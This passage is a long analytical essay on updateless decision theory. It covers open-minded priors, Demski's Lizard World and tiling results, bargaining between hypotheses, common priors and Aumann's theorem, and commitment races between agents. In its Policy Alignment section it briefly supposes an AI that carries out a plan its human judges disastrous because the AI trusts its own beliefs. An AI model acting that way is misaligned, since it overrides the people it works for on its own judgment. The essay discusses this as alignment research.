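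Macé and colleagues define two kinds of open-minded agent. One always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior. The other does the same unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it previously found acceptable. They prefer the first, which loses less when p is 1/2. In that case, the exploitable Alice loses 1 and the unexploitable Alice loses 5 on average.

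This comparison takes the revised prior for granted. An adversary that can choose what Alice thinks of might mention only the possibilities that make swerving look wise. Alice would then base her prior on a selective list, much as the made-to-order predictor reasoned from a record with the tails removed. To protect herself, she would have to consider why she was hearing about these possibilities and not others.

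An open-minded agent might also choose to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons. Staying open-minded may take more computation. The agent may fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Or others may treat it differently once it has closed its mind, for example because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. The third reason applies to Alice if she expects to meet mostly normal predictors.

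### One toss, many payments

A prior can also include too much. Abram Demski discusses this problem in *In defense of open minded UDT* (August 2024), which takes up the idea of open-minded updatelessness. He begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. A week after the agent pays $100, Omega asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss, and it intends to return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay.

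Paying is worth $4,950 every week by the agent's prior, so an updateless agent always pays, and after a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000. Demski stipulates that the agent can afford this and values every dollar equally. He still expects many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of the coin.

Wei Dai commented that paying every time seemed fine to him. Another reader thought the problem was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. This objection is good because the agent learns nothing about the toss after the first week, so any reason to refuse in week 100 already applied in week 1. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and recommended his other example, Lizard World.

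Lizard World, whose lizards reward agents for updating, poses the same kind of problem as anti-muggers. Suppose the agent's prior probability of living there is q, and the lizards would pay it L dollars for a policy of refusing muggings on Earth. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − q) dollars and refusing is worth qL dollars. The agent therefore refuses if L is above $4,950 when q is 1/2, or above $242,550 when q is 2%.

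Demski concludes that it is misleading to say that updateless agents pay Omega. They pay if their prior matches the story, but a real agent needs a broad prior, which includes lizards, to first learn that it is in such a story.

Dai asked whether this problem was special to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might start out convinced that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve both problems. Demski replied that an ordinary Bayesian has other protections. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually keeps the probability of unfounded ones low. People can also correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. None of this helps an updateless agent much, because only the original probability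 of Lizard World matters, and Lizard World may not be especially complicated.

Demski's reply is right about hypotheses that make predictions about life on Earth, since an ordinary Bayesian can find out that they are false and stop acting on them. It is weaker against Dai's god, who leaves no trace until after we die. Dai thought the difficulty had less to do with learning than with working out what our priors should be. On that view, the agent should ask whether it should ever have assigned Lizard World a probability of 1/2.

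Demski also considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the beliefs the agent would have at time t if it had updated on everything it had seen. The condition requires the agent to evaluate policies at time t by P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but can lag behind t. If the lag is 52 weeks, the agent in the repeated mugging pays $5,200 over a year, then stops because the beliefs it uses now include the toss. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent can go on paying, since its year-old beliefs never include the latest toss. With the same lag, the agent also starts to discount the lizards after a year on Earth.

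The result depends on the lag, which the condition doesn't set. With no lag, the agent is an ordinary updating agent that refuses every mugging. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn in a way that looks bad, but he does not insist that rational agents must satisfy it. He leaves open whether some rich prior would let an updateless agent come to act on what it has learned without any change to its decision rule.

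Eventual Learning treats the coin and the lizards alike, although only the lizard case shows a fault in the prior. Even odds were right for the coin, so an agent that stops paying gives up an expected $4,950 a week, according to a prior it still accepts. On the revised-prior view, the agent can leave the coin at one half and lower its weight on Lizard World because it decides that weight was never justified.

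### Would an updateless agent keep its own rule?

Demski's imaginary opponent in *In defense of open minded UDT* thinks an updateless agent should never change its prior. Such an agent gives up utility in its actual situation only when it expects to gain more in some other possible situation. The opponent considers this a good reason to give up utility and complains that Demski wants the agent to ignore it. Demski answers that the reason is only as good as the prior it depends on.

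The opponent also argues that any agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied that he knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, which would prove that an updateless agent would keep its decision rule even if it could replace it. Without such a proof, updateless agents might want to change themselves too. Demski expected that an agent with a broad prior probably would, out of ignorance.

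Seven months later, Demski and colleagues sketched several such theorems. The simplest covers the version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, meaning that the agent's utility depends on what it does and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

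Demski and colleagues therefore prove a second kind of result for Dai's earlier version, which chooses a response to each observation separately. For this result, the agent needn't know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the same rule. But the result requires more assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one observation, and the agent's separate choices must not interfere with one another. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

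Demski's 2024 remark is therefore out of date, though the new results are preliminary and rest on strong assumptions. The results also support the opponent less than one might expect. Every comparison in the proofs uses the agent's prior p, so the proofs apply equally to an agent whose prior gives half its weight to lizards, as long as it thinks the lizards care only about what it does. Such an agent sees no benefit in changing its rule, but that doesn't make its prior good. The proofs also consider only modifications that fix what the agent does after particular observations, and not the agent deciding that p was a mistake.

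The fairness assumption can also be disputed. A reader of *In defense of open minded UDT* doubted the opponent's claim because a decision to modify oneself now and a decision to act later can be correlated with different things. A human who programs an AI probably decides much as other humans do, while the AI's choice a thousand years later may resemble the choices of other advanced AIs. Demski thought that a tiling theorem would have to assume there are no such differences. The second kind of theorem does this by assuming that modifying a response is worth as much as having had the modified response all along.

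Demski and colleagues describe the prior of an agent that is uncertain about mathematics as terrible, and they don't want it to interfere too much once better information arrives. An updateless agent can sometimes use such information without revising its prior. In one of their examples, a mugger shows the agent some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias. As with the test of the marble's colour, the agent acts on this evidence if the mugger keeps the tosses the same in the imagined case, and ignores it if the mugger averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen. Either way, the agent uses its original prior, which was adequate. A prior that left out biased coins would have needed revision.

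### Which prior is the right one

Demski had recommended a particular prior for one kind of agent six years earlier. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), which he first called "Policy Approval", he considers an AI that works on behalf of a human. On the usual plan, the AI learns what the human values and pursues it using its own beliefs. Demski argues that it should use the human's beliefs as well, and choose

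argmax over a of E_H(u_H | the AI does a when it has information e)

where u_H is the human's utility and E_H is an expectation by the human's probabilities. The human has not updated on e, so this is the updateless rule with the human's prior in place of the AI's.

The two approaches lead to different choices when a digit of pi serves as the coin. Suppose the AI started out with the first million digits in memory, while the human knows a hundred. The AI refuses to pay Omega if it uses its own prior, though the human would want it to pay. The choices can also differ when no predictor is involved. If a plan looks excellent to the AI and disastrous to the human, and there is no time to find out who is right, the AI carries it out if it uses its own beliefs but not if it uses the human's.

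A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner would disapprove. Demski answered that if the owner considers the AI reliable about lotteries, she will approve of its buying tickets when it is sure. If she doesn't, she has no reason to want the purchase. This seems right about what the owner wants, though she loses the prize if her distrust is mistaken. Demski also answered the worry that human beliefs are poor by pointing out that an updateless agent mostly acts as if it had updated, so the AI could still use everything people would want it to learn from.

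The opponent in *In defense of open minded UDT* gives similar advice. He says to build exactly our own prior into an updateless AI, since a broader one would sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in. Demski replies that nobody can write that prior down. Suppose people have narrowed it to two candidates, and the AI could work out which is correct. The wrong candidate may be so bad that an AI which gives both equal weight forever would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. The opponent agrees that the AI should learn which is correct and stop using the other. Demski then says that people, like this AI, are still working out which prior is right, so they should let theirs change too.

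This argument applies to far more agents than the Chicken example does, since it doesn't require anyone to have overlooked a possibility. But it works only if there is a correct prior to find. Demski says the uncertainty is more about which beliefs we endorse than about what we believe. A prior would then have to meet some standard beyond being the agent's own. He points out that the usual problems already rely on such a standard. The case for paying Omega starts by stipulating a fair coin, but for a strict subjectivist no coin is really fair, since each toss lands one way and the odds only describe someone's ignorance.

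Demski calls a toss fair if he can naturally regard it as part of a series in which heads seems to approach half of the results and he can find no other pattern to exploit. This clearly implies that the agent should use 0.001 as the probability of heads for a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses, whatever Omega believes. The urn is harder because it holds a single marble. The agent might place it in a series with other urns, or with other questions that had the same market price. These series could give different probabilities of red, so someone would still have to say which one is natural.

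### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent can also choose a prior by treating each hypothesis in it as a party with its own interests and looking for a policy that all of them could accept. Demski credits this suggestion to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor. In Nash bargaining, a standard method, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get without an agreement.

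Demski applies this to a mugging in which Omega visits five times and uses the same coin toss each time. The agent starts with $500, and Demski assumes that both sides end up with nothing if negotiations fail.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
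| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

If money has constant value, paying exactly twice is never better than both paying five times and refusing throughout. It ties with them only when heads has a weight of 1/101, far below the one half appropriate for a fair coin. Paying twice may still appeal to someone who would pay in the first week of the repeated mugging but not in the hundredth.

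The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Without an agreement, the agent could refuse to pay and keep its $500 whether the coin landed heads or tails. Compared with refusing, each payment gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so the tails side would never agree to one. Demski acknowledges that the side that pays gets nothing back in a single mugging, but he imagines that it might agree to pay as part of a larger bargain.

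Demski developed the idea further in *Geometric UDT* (2025), using a problem about an AI that has to learn what people value. People value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the AI will soon discover which. Filling the universe with what they value is worth 100 if that is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, and filling it with the other is worth nothing. An updateless AI makes whichever one people turn out to value, because that has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50.

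The answer changes if people who love rainbows also want rainbows made in the possible world where people love puppies, and people who love puppies also want puppies made in the world where people love rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses about human values "nosy neighbours". Under each one, a policy's value depends on what the AI would do in both worlds.

| AI's policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Average |
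|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI now always makes rainbows, even when it clearly sees that people love puppies. Demski proposes that the hypotheses should bargain, and that if they fail to agree, the AI should do what an updating agent would do. Each hypothesis is then guaranteed at least what it would get from an updating AI. In this example, neither can gain without the other losing, so the AI makes whatever people turn out to value. An updateless agent could reach the same policy by giving rainbows a weight of 9/19, at which all three policies tie. Demski calls such weights a fair prior, as opposed to the agent's honest prior of one half. He believes the method also works when the agent is uncertain which prior is correct.

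The commenter cousin_it argued that the AI should always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make and, if people care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which one they are in. Demski replied that this holds if the even odds fully describe what people want, but not if they have true values that they are still unsure of. In that case, he said, they know that his method does better by those values, whatever they are. The table supports this only if his method is compared with always making the wrong thing. People who love rainbows get 100 from his method, but would have got 200 from an AI that always made rainbows. His method guarantees that people get something, but it gives up 5 in expected value under the honest prior.

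Demski also describes a more technical flaw, which arises when any policy that is better under one hypothesis is worse under another. The product of gains then never rises above zero, so the method can't distinguish a policy that is better under all the other hypotheses from no agreement at all. In a very broad set, every hypothesis may have such an opposite, in which case no policy is better under all of them. He suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses large enough to be very likely to include the correct one.

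Whether an agent that bargains between hypotheses pays Omega depends on which hypotheses are the parties. If they are heads and tails, and the fallback is to refuse, the agent turns down Nesov's original offer because paying gains nothing under tails. If they are two priors that give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the agent pays, because paying is worth $4,950 under the first and $2,930 under the second. In the urn case, where the stakes are equal at 1,000, paying is worth −400 under a prior of 0.3 for red and +200 under a prior of 0.6, so the agent refuses. Bargaining between priors therefore keeps the agent updateless about the toss, but any one prior can block a deal unless it gets something in return. For example, including a prior that gives heads 0.005 would make the agent refuse Nesov's offer, because paying is worth −$49.50 under that prior.

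## Different information or different priors

The choice between the agent's prior and the predictor's beliefs depends a good deal on why they differ. Bargaining between a prior of 0.3 and a prior of 0.6 assumes that the two parties disagreed before seeing any evidence. But they can also disagree because one has seen evidence that the other hasn't, and they could then settle the matter by sharing what they know.

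### Splitting the disagreement

Under the common prior assumption, parties who disagree differ only in their information and started from the same probabilities. Write P for the shared prior and I for everything the predictor knows. The predictor's beliefs are then

Q(w) = P(w | I)

so an agent that uses Q is using its own prior, updated on the predictor's evidence instead of its own.

Suppose that the agent and Omega both initially assign heads a probability of 0.5, with Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000. Before learning how the coin landed, the agent privately runs a test that is right 99.5% of the time, and the test indicates tails. The agent now assigns heads a probability of 0.005, so the policy of paying is worth 10,100 × 0.005 − 100 = −$49.50 by its current beliefs. The policy is worth $4,950 by the agent's prior and by Omega's beliefs, which are both still 0.5. The agent should therefore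 pay on both the own-prior view and the predictor's-beliefs view, and would refuse only if it evaluated the policy by its current beliefs.

Now suppose neither party has any evidence about the coin, but the agent's prior is 0.001 and Omega's is 0.5. As with the agent's old coin, paying is worth −$89.90 by the agent's prior and $4,950 by Omega's beliefs. Here the two views conflict, and the parties can't resolve this by sharing evidence because they have none.

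An intermediate rule separates these cases. The agent evaluates policies by its own prior, conditioned only on what the predictor knows:

Σ P(w | I)·U(w, policy, r)

P is now the agent's own prior, whether or not the predictor shares it, and r is still the predictor's response. This is a more exact version of the proposal that the agent should copy the predictor's ignorance but not its errors.

| Weights | Both start at 0.5, and the agent runs a private test | Agent starts at 0.001 and Omega at 0.5, with no evidence |
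|---|---|---|
| Agent's current beliefs | −$49.50 | −$89.90 |
| Agent's prior | +$4,950 | −$89.90 |
| Predictor's beliefs | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Agent's prior, given what the predictor knows | +$4,950 | −$89.90 |

The second and fourth rows match because Omega has no evidence about the coin in either case. They differ when Omega has evidence. Suppose that in the urn case Omega started with even odds on red, then saw evidence favouring red by 3 to 2, which raised its probability of red to 0.6. An agent that started at 0.45 and used only its prior would refuse to pay, since paying would be worth −100. If it conditions on Omega's evidence, its odds on red become 9/11 × 3/2 = 27/22, a probability of about 0.55, and paying is worth about +102. An agent that started at 0.3 reaches only 0.39 on the same evidence and refuses under both rules.

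So when the agent gives red a probability of 0.3 and Omega gives it 0.6, whether the agent pays under the intermediate rule depends on how it reached 0.3. If it started at even odds and private evidence lowered its probability to 0.3, the rule assigns red 0.6 and the agent pays. If it started at 0.3 and has seen no evidence since, it refuses.

The rule has a better justification than modesty about one's own evidence. If Omega doesn't know what the agent's test showed, it will usually have to imagine the test too, and in the tails case the imagined test nearly always indicates tails. Judged by the prior, a policy of paying only when the test indicates heads is therefore worth $24.75, while paying whatever the test shows is worth $4,950.

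But a predictor can keep the agent's evidence the same without knowing what it is. Suppose that Omega copies the agent's memory after the test, doesn't read it, and runs the copy with only the toss changed. The policy of paying only when the test indicates heads is now worth

0.5 × (0.995 × 10,000 − 0.005 × 100) = $4,974.75

which is $24.75 more than always paying. The agent should use the test, although Omega has no idea what it showed. As the argument in *Doubts about Updatelessness* implies, the agent should learn from whatever the predictor holds fixed. The predictor's knowledge is a convenient guide to that and sometimes a wrong one. The intermediate rule also needs a date, like the predictor's-beliefs view, since conditioning on what Omega knows after it has seen tails makes the agent refuse. And with two differently informed predictors, the rule can still lead the agent into a sure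 loss.

### A predictor that knows more

Omega will often have better evidence than the agent, and it seems foolish to ignore a better informed party. Philosophers have studied this kind of deference mainly through the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It concerns a person's attitude to their own future beliefs:

P(A | my later probability for A is x) = x

If you are sure that tomorrow you will give rain an 80% chance, you should give it 80% now. This principle has obvious exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) describes the critics' favourite examples as variations on Ulysses, who could foresee that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. You should not adopt now the beliefs you expect to hold under such an influence. Spohn (2023) reports that the principle is now well known to hold only under restrictions.

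Haim Gaifman applied the same condition to other people's beliefs. An agent treats someone as an expert about A if, on learning that person's probability for A, it adopts the same probability. An agent that treats Omega as an expert about the marble will give red a probability of 0.6 once it learns that Omega does.

With a common prior, the agent doesn't need a special principle to get this result. Suppose that Omega has learned one of several possible bodies of evidence, and that the agent has no evidence of its own. Group together all the bodies of evidence that would lead Omega to give red 0.6. Conditional on each of them, the shared prior also gives red 0.6, so the average over the group is 0.6. When Omega announces its figure, the agent learns that Omega's evidence is in this group and arrives at 0.6 by ordinary conditioning.

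Ordinary conditioning also shows when to stop deferring. Suppose the agent and Omega both start at even odds between red and blue. The agent's private test favours blue by 7 to 3, so its probability of red falls to 0.3. Omega's separate evidence favours red by 3 to 2, so Omega's probability of red rises to 0.6. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the colour, the combined odds on red are 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/14, or a probability of 0.39. An agent that adopted Omega's 0.6 would ignore its own test. Adam Elga allows for this by distinguishing an expert from what he calls a guru, whose opinion one adopts only after conditioning it on whatever one knows and the guru doesn't. Treating Omega as a guru also gives 0.39.

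Ned Hall distinguishes people who deserve deference because they have more information from those who deserve it because they are better at judging what the information supports. The common prior argument applies only to people with more information. If Omega's advantage is that it started with a better prior, the agent needs some reason to think so, such as a record in which about 60% of the claims to which Omega assigned probability 0.6 turned out true. The agent can condition on that record like any other evidence. To do so, the agent's own prior has to include the possibility that Omega is a good judge, but most reasonable priors do.

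Conditioning on Omega's announcement is harder if the agent doesn't know Omega's prior. An announcement of 0.6 implies evidence favouring red by 3 to 2 if Omega started at even odds, but evidence against red by 8 to 3 if it started at 0.8. An agent that starts at even odds should move to 0.6 in the first case and to 0.27 in the second, which at the urn means +200 and about −455 respectively.

These are reasons for the agent to change its beliefs, and a defender of the own-prior view can accept them all. They also tend to favour updating over paying, since the best informed Omega has already seen the blue marble.

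### The common prior assumption

Game theorists have argued for decades about whether rational parties with the same information can hold different beliefs. John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 showed how to analyse games in which players are unsure about one another, and nearly all later applications assume that the players share a common prior. In his slides on *Trade and Information*, Morris states the Harsanyi doctrine as "Differences in Beliefs are explained by Differences in Information".

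In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a surprising consequence of the doctrine. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

To see why, suppose it were common knowledge in the urn example that the agent gives red probability 0.3 and Omega gives it 0.6. Let E be the strongest statement that is common knowledge between them. The agent must give red 0.3 in every state of information compatible with E, since otherwise its 0.3 would not be common knowledge. The agent's prior probability of red given E is an average over those states, so it is also 0.3. By the same reasoning, Omega's prior probability of red given E is 0.6, so the two must have different priors.

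This limits when different information can explain the dispute. The agent with the private test can stay at 0.005 while Omega stays at 0.5 only as long as the agent's figure isn't common knowledge. If the agent announces its figure and Omega trusts it, Omega moves to 0.005 as well. An agent that evaluates policies by Omega's latest beliefs could therefore turn a deal worth $4,950 into one worth −$49.50 by mentioning the test. It would be odd if the merits of paying depended on whether the agent had mentioned it, and a defender of the predictor's-beliefs view would presumably go back to what Omega believed before the conversation.

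When two parties have openly stated their estimates and neither revises, Aumann's theorem suggests that their priors differ, although one may simply not trust the other to be honest or to reason well. People often disagree in public, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, treats this as perhaps the most compelling objection to common priors, since an assumption that rules out open disagreement will fail to explain much of what people do. He also asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision maker. This question has particular force for anyone who regards a prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each possible world.

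Morris explains in his slides that the assumption requires an earlier stage at which the parties had identical beliefs about everything, including the signals they might later receive. He considers the assumption meaningful, but doesn't think it follows from economists' usual idea of rationality. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* raises the more basic concern that the usual justifications for a commonly known model don't show that the players have any prior over its situations. This is a problem for the own-prior view and the intermediate rule as well. The agent in Nesov's story learned of the game and the toss together, so it never went through the kind of earlier stage Morris describes.

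Hedoin suggests that symmetric reasoning could explain common priors better than Bayesian rationality does. But a predictor that simulates the agent's reasoning step by step can still have a different prior, because it can follow that reasoning without believing it. Similarly, a person can predict what a superstitious friend will do on Friday the 13th without sharing the superstition.

Hanson (2006) gives a defence of common priors that bears more directly on the agent's choice, arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Suppose that a factory made both the agent and Omega and tossed a coin to decide which would start with a prior of 0.3 for red and which with 0.6, and the agent got 0.3. If both accept this history, neither can think that its own prior is better connected to the marble's colour. The agent then has a reason to revise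 its prior, as the revised-prior view recommends, but not a reason to move all the way to 0.6. If it splits the difference at 0.45, paying is still worth −100. The case of the predictor made to order is different because the agent knows that a builder picked Omega's prior to make an offer look good, and it may have no reason to think its own prior was picked that way.

### What evidence does to a difference in priors

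If the parties share all their evidence, any remaining disagreement comes from their priors and can last a long time. Suppose the agent's prior for red is 0.3 and Omega's is 0.6, and both watch a test that they agree gets the colour right 70% of the time.

| | Agent's probability of red | Omega's probability of red | Omega's odds divided by the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.300 | 0.600 | 3.5 |
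| After a result of red | 0.500 | 0.778 | 3.5 |
| After a result of blue | 0.155 | 0.391 | 3.5 |

The probabilities change, but one party's odds remain three and a half times the other's. So the parties' beliefs still constrain each other even when their priors differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, following Morris, makes the general point that dropping the common prior does not mean "anything can happen".

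The parties also disagree about where the evidence will lead. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, each of two people with different priors expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own prior on average. In the table's example, the agent gives a red result a probability of 0.42, so it expects Omega's probability to fall from 0.6 to an average of 0.55. Omega gives a red result a probability of 0.54, so it expects the agent's probability to rise from 0.3 to an average of 0.34. Waiting for more evidence before choosing the weights may be sensible, but each will agree to it expecting the other to move towards their own view.

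If the agent can't see the evidence, it may be unable to tell whether it and Omega have different information or different priors. Suppose it knows what Omega believes about the coin, what Omega thinks the agent believes, what Omega thinks the agent thinks Omega believes, and so on for any finite number of steps. If the model has finitely many situations and the two priors give zero probability to the same ones, another model with a common prior always fits all of those facts. So to apply the intermediate rule, the agent has to know something about how Omega got its beliefs.

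### Persuasion between parties with different priors

Economists have models in which one party plans around the beliefs of another who started from a different prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara 2016), a sender chooses an experiment, and a receiver sees the result, updates on it, and takes an action that affects them both. The sender has no private information and can't hide the result, so she can influence the receiver only by choosing the experiment. Both know that their priors differ, and they agree on how likely each result is in each possible state.

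The sender's payoff when she and the receiver hold beliefs q^S and q^R is

v(q^S, q^R) = Σ q^S(θ)·u_S(a(q^R), θ)

Here θ is the true state, u_S is the sender's utility, and a(q^R) is the action that is best for the receiver by his own beliefs. The receiver's beliefs determine his action, and the sender's beliefs determine how much weight she gives to each state in which he takes it. Similarly, in Garrabrant's card game, player A has to use B's prior to predict B's announcement but can still use her own to compare the results.

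In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. He therefore works harder than he would if he shared her beliefs, which is what she wants, so it might seem that she has no reason to try to change his beliefs.

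She can do better with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to about 1.83, because he then thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. He gives the result that raises his effort a probability of 0.6, and she gives it 0.9.

| Politician's choice | Expected effort by her beliefs | Expected effort by the bureaucrat's beliefs |
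|---|---|---|
| No test | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reveal the benefit exactly | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Reveal only whether it is 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The bureaucrat expects no test to change his effort on average, since he can't expect to change his own mind in a particular direction. A politician who used his beliefs to compare her three options would be indifferent between them. She might then reveal everything and, by her own beliefs, lose 0.6 of effort.

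Alonso and Câmara also show that the sender's problem can be rewritten with the receiver's prior by multiplying her utility in each state by the ratio of her prior to his. In the example, the politician would have to count effort at 8.5 times its value if the benefit is 1 and at a tenth of its value if the benefit is 2. They remark that such a utility function is often hard to interpret and to justify economically. The same calculation turns an agent that uses the predictor's weights into an agent with different values.

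Alonso and Câmara's model is a precedent for the own-prior view, but not much of an argument for it. They assume that the sender maximises expected utility by her own beliefs because they want to know what she would do. They take no position on which prior is correct, or on whether the politician should have learned something from the bureaucrat's enthusiasm. They suggest that open disagreement may come from a lack of records that could have brought the parties to a consensus. It may also arise when people misjudge how much others' information differs from their own, and so mistake a difference of information for a difference of priors.

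### An agent that doesn't know its predictor

Every version of the predictor's-beliefs view needs a predictor whose beliefs the agent can use. In the game of Chicken from *Open-minded updatelessness*, Alice faces a predictor that is either normal or crazy. The crazy predictor assigns probability 1 to being crazy, which implies that she should swerve and lose 1 instead of 10, while the normal predictor assigns it probability 0, which implies that she should always dare. Alice can't follow both recommendations, because she sees the same dare from either predictor.

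Conditioning her own prior on what the predictor knows doesn't help her either. The predictor knows which type it is, so the intermediate rule tells her to condition on the one thing she needs to find out. She has to average over the types. If k is a type of predictor, r_k is its response, and W_k stands for the weights she would use if she knew she faced that type, her policy should maximise

Σ P(k) Σ W_k(w)·U(w, policy, r_k)

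The two views can still disagree about W_k, but P(k) has to be Alice's own because no single predictor can supply it. In Chicken, P(crazy) is the only probability that matters.

Alice could try to take P(k) from what predictors believed before they knew their own type. Suppose that they have all seen a survey in which 5% of predictors were crazy, while Alice's prior is 20%. Swerving is worth −1. Always daring is worth −0.5 at 5% and −2 at 20%, so she should dare if she uses the survey's figure and swerve if she uses her own. If she has also seen the survey and thinks it was well done, she should probably move close to 5% anyway. If she thinks that crazy predictors don't answer surveys, she has a reason to stay at 20%, and the predictors' confidence in the survey doesn't remove that reason. Either way, she relies on her own judgment of the survey.

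### Updateless agents with different priors

Alice at least faces a predictor whose behaviour is fixed. When two updateless agents face each other, they must choose their policies at the same time, each relying on its own prior about what the other will choose. Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that such agents may fail to coordinate.

He argues that an agent can respond well to another party by letting its action depend on what it learns about that party, but that this also gives the other party some control over the action, as when Alice swerves in response to a dare. An updateless agent uses its prior to decide in advance how far to let its actions depend on new information. No rule for making this decision works well whatever the agent believes. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash, and may do so before thinking very much,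 since each could worry that further thought will weaken its position.

Chicken gives a simple version of the problem. Two agents each choose whether to commit to daring, and each expects to lose 1 if it stays free to swerve. An agent that thinks there is a 5% chance the other has committed expects to lose only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 by committing, so it commits. If both agents reason this way, they each lose 10, even though each followed the policy that was best by its own prior.

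In this example, the agents crash because each one's prior is badly wrong about the other, even though their priors are identical. If one of them gave the other a 20% chance of having committed, it would stay free to swerve, and they would avoid the crash. Different priors make such mistakes easier, since an agent can't work out what the other will do by consulting its own beliefs.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this picture of updatelessness. On his account, an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. It reacts as its past self would have wanted, so the information can't hurt its coordination with its other possible selves. Soto agreed with this account but said that his argument already allowed for it. The agent still has to choose how its actions will depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors will choose differently. Soto's response seems right, because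 his worry is about two agents that are each perfectly consistent, and Yudkowsky's reply only shows how a single agent can stay consistent with itself.

Soto argues that even sufficiently intelligent agents would not necessarily find a way to avoid such crashes. He says that greater intelligence helps with tasks whose difficulty stays the same, such as beating a human at Go, but not necessarily with beating a copy of oneself. As both sides become more intelligent, they get better at coordinating and also at taking advantage of each other. He grants that the first effect may outweigh the second, but says that relying on this requires an additional assumption.

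One commenter suggested that agents should learn freely about mathematics and be updateless only about what they observe, so that nobody has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that one can draw this line sharply and expected that some agents would not respect it, especially if they began with very different priors and made commitments before their beliefs had time to converge. Shared evidence usually brings two parties' beliefs closer in the long run, but a commitment made at the start preserves their initial difference.

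Another commenter proposed a way to discourage early commitments. The agents first try to agree on something fair, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected loss of 0.5. If one of them commits to daring instead, the other sometimes dares back. With Chicken's payoffs, it has to do so more than one time in twenty to make the committed agent's expected loss greater than 0.5. An agent that threatens to dare back loses little if the threat works. Against an opponent that dares regardless, daring back one time in twenty raises its expected loss from 1 to 1.45.

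Soto replied that whether this is a good policy also depends on the agent's prior, because the other side might have its own idea of what is fair and punish anyone who departs from it. Two agents that insist on different fair outcomes can crash, just as they can when both insist on winning.

In the same discussion, a defender of open-minded updatelessness argued more narrowly that the approach can itself recommend stopping if an agent knows of specific reasons why continuing might hurt it, such as a party that would punish it for doing so, and gives them enough weight. If the agent knows of no such reasons, the defender thought it would be arbitrary to assume that the approach does more harm than good. This fairly answers the charge that open-minded agents ignore the danger, although two such agents can still disagree about how much weight the danger deserves.

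If two agents follow the predictor's-beliefs view and each adopts the other's beliefs, they swap weights, and their weights still differ. At the urn, the agent that gave red 0.3 now gives it 0.6, and the other goes from 0.6 to 0.3. Sharing the same weights would remove one source of disagreement about policies. They could do this if only one of them deferred, or if both adopted some third set of probabilities, but they would first have to agree on which.
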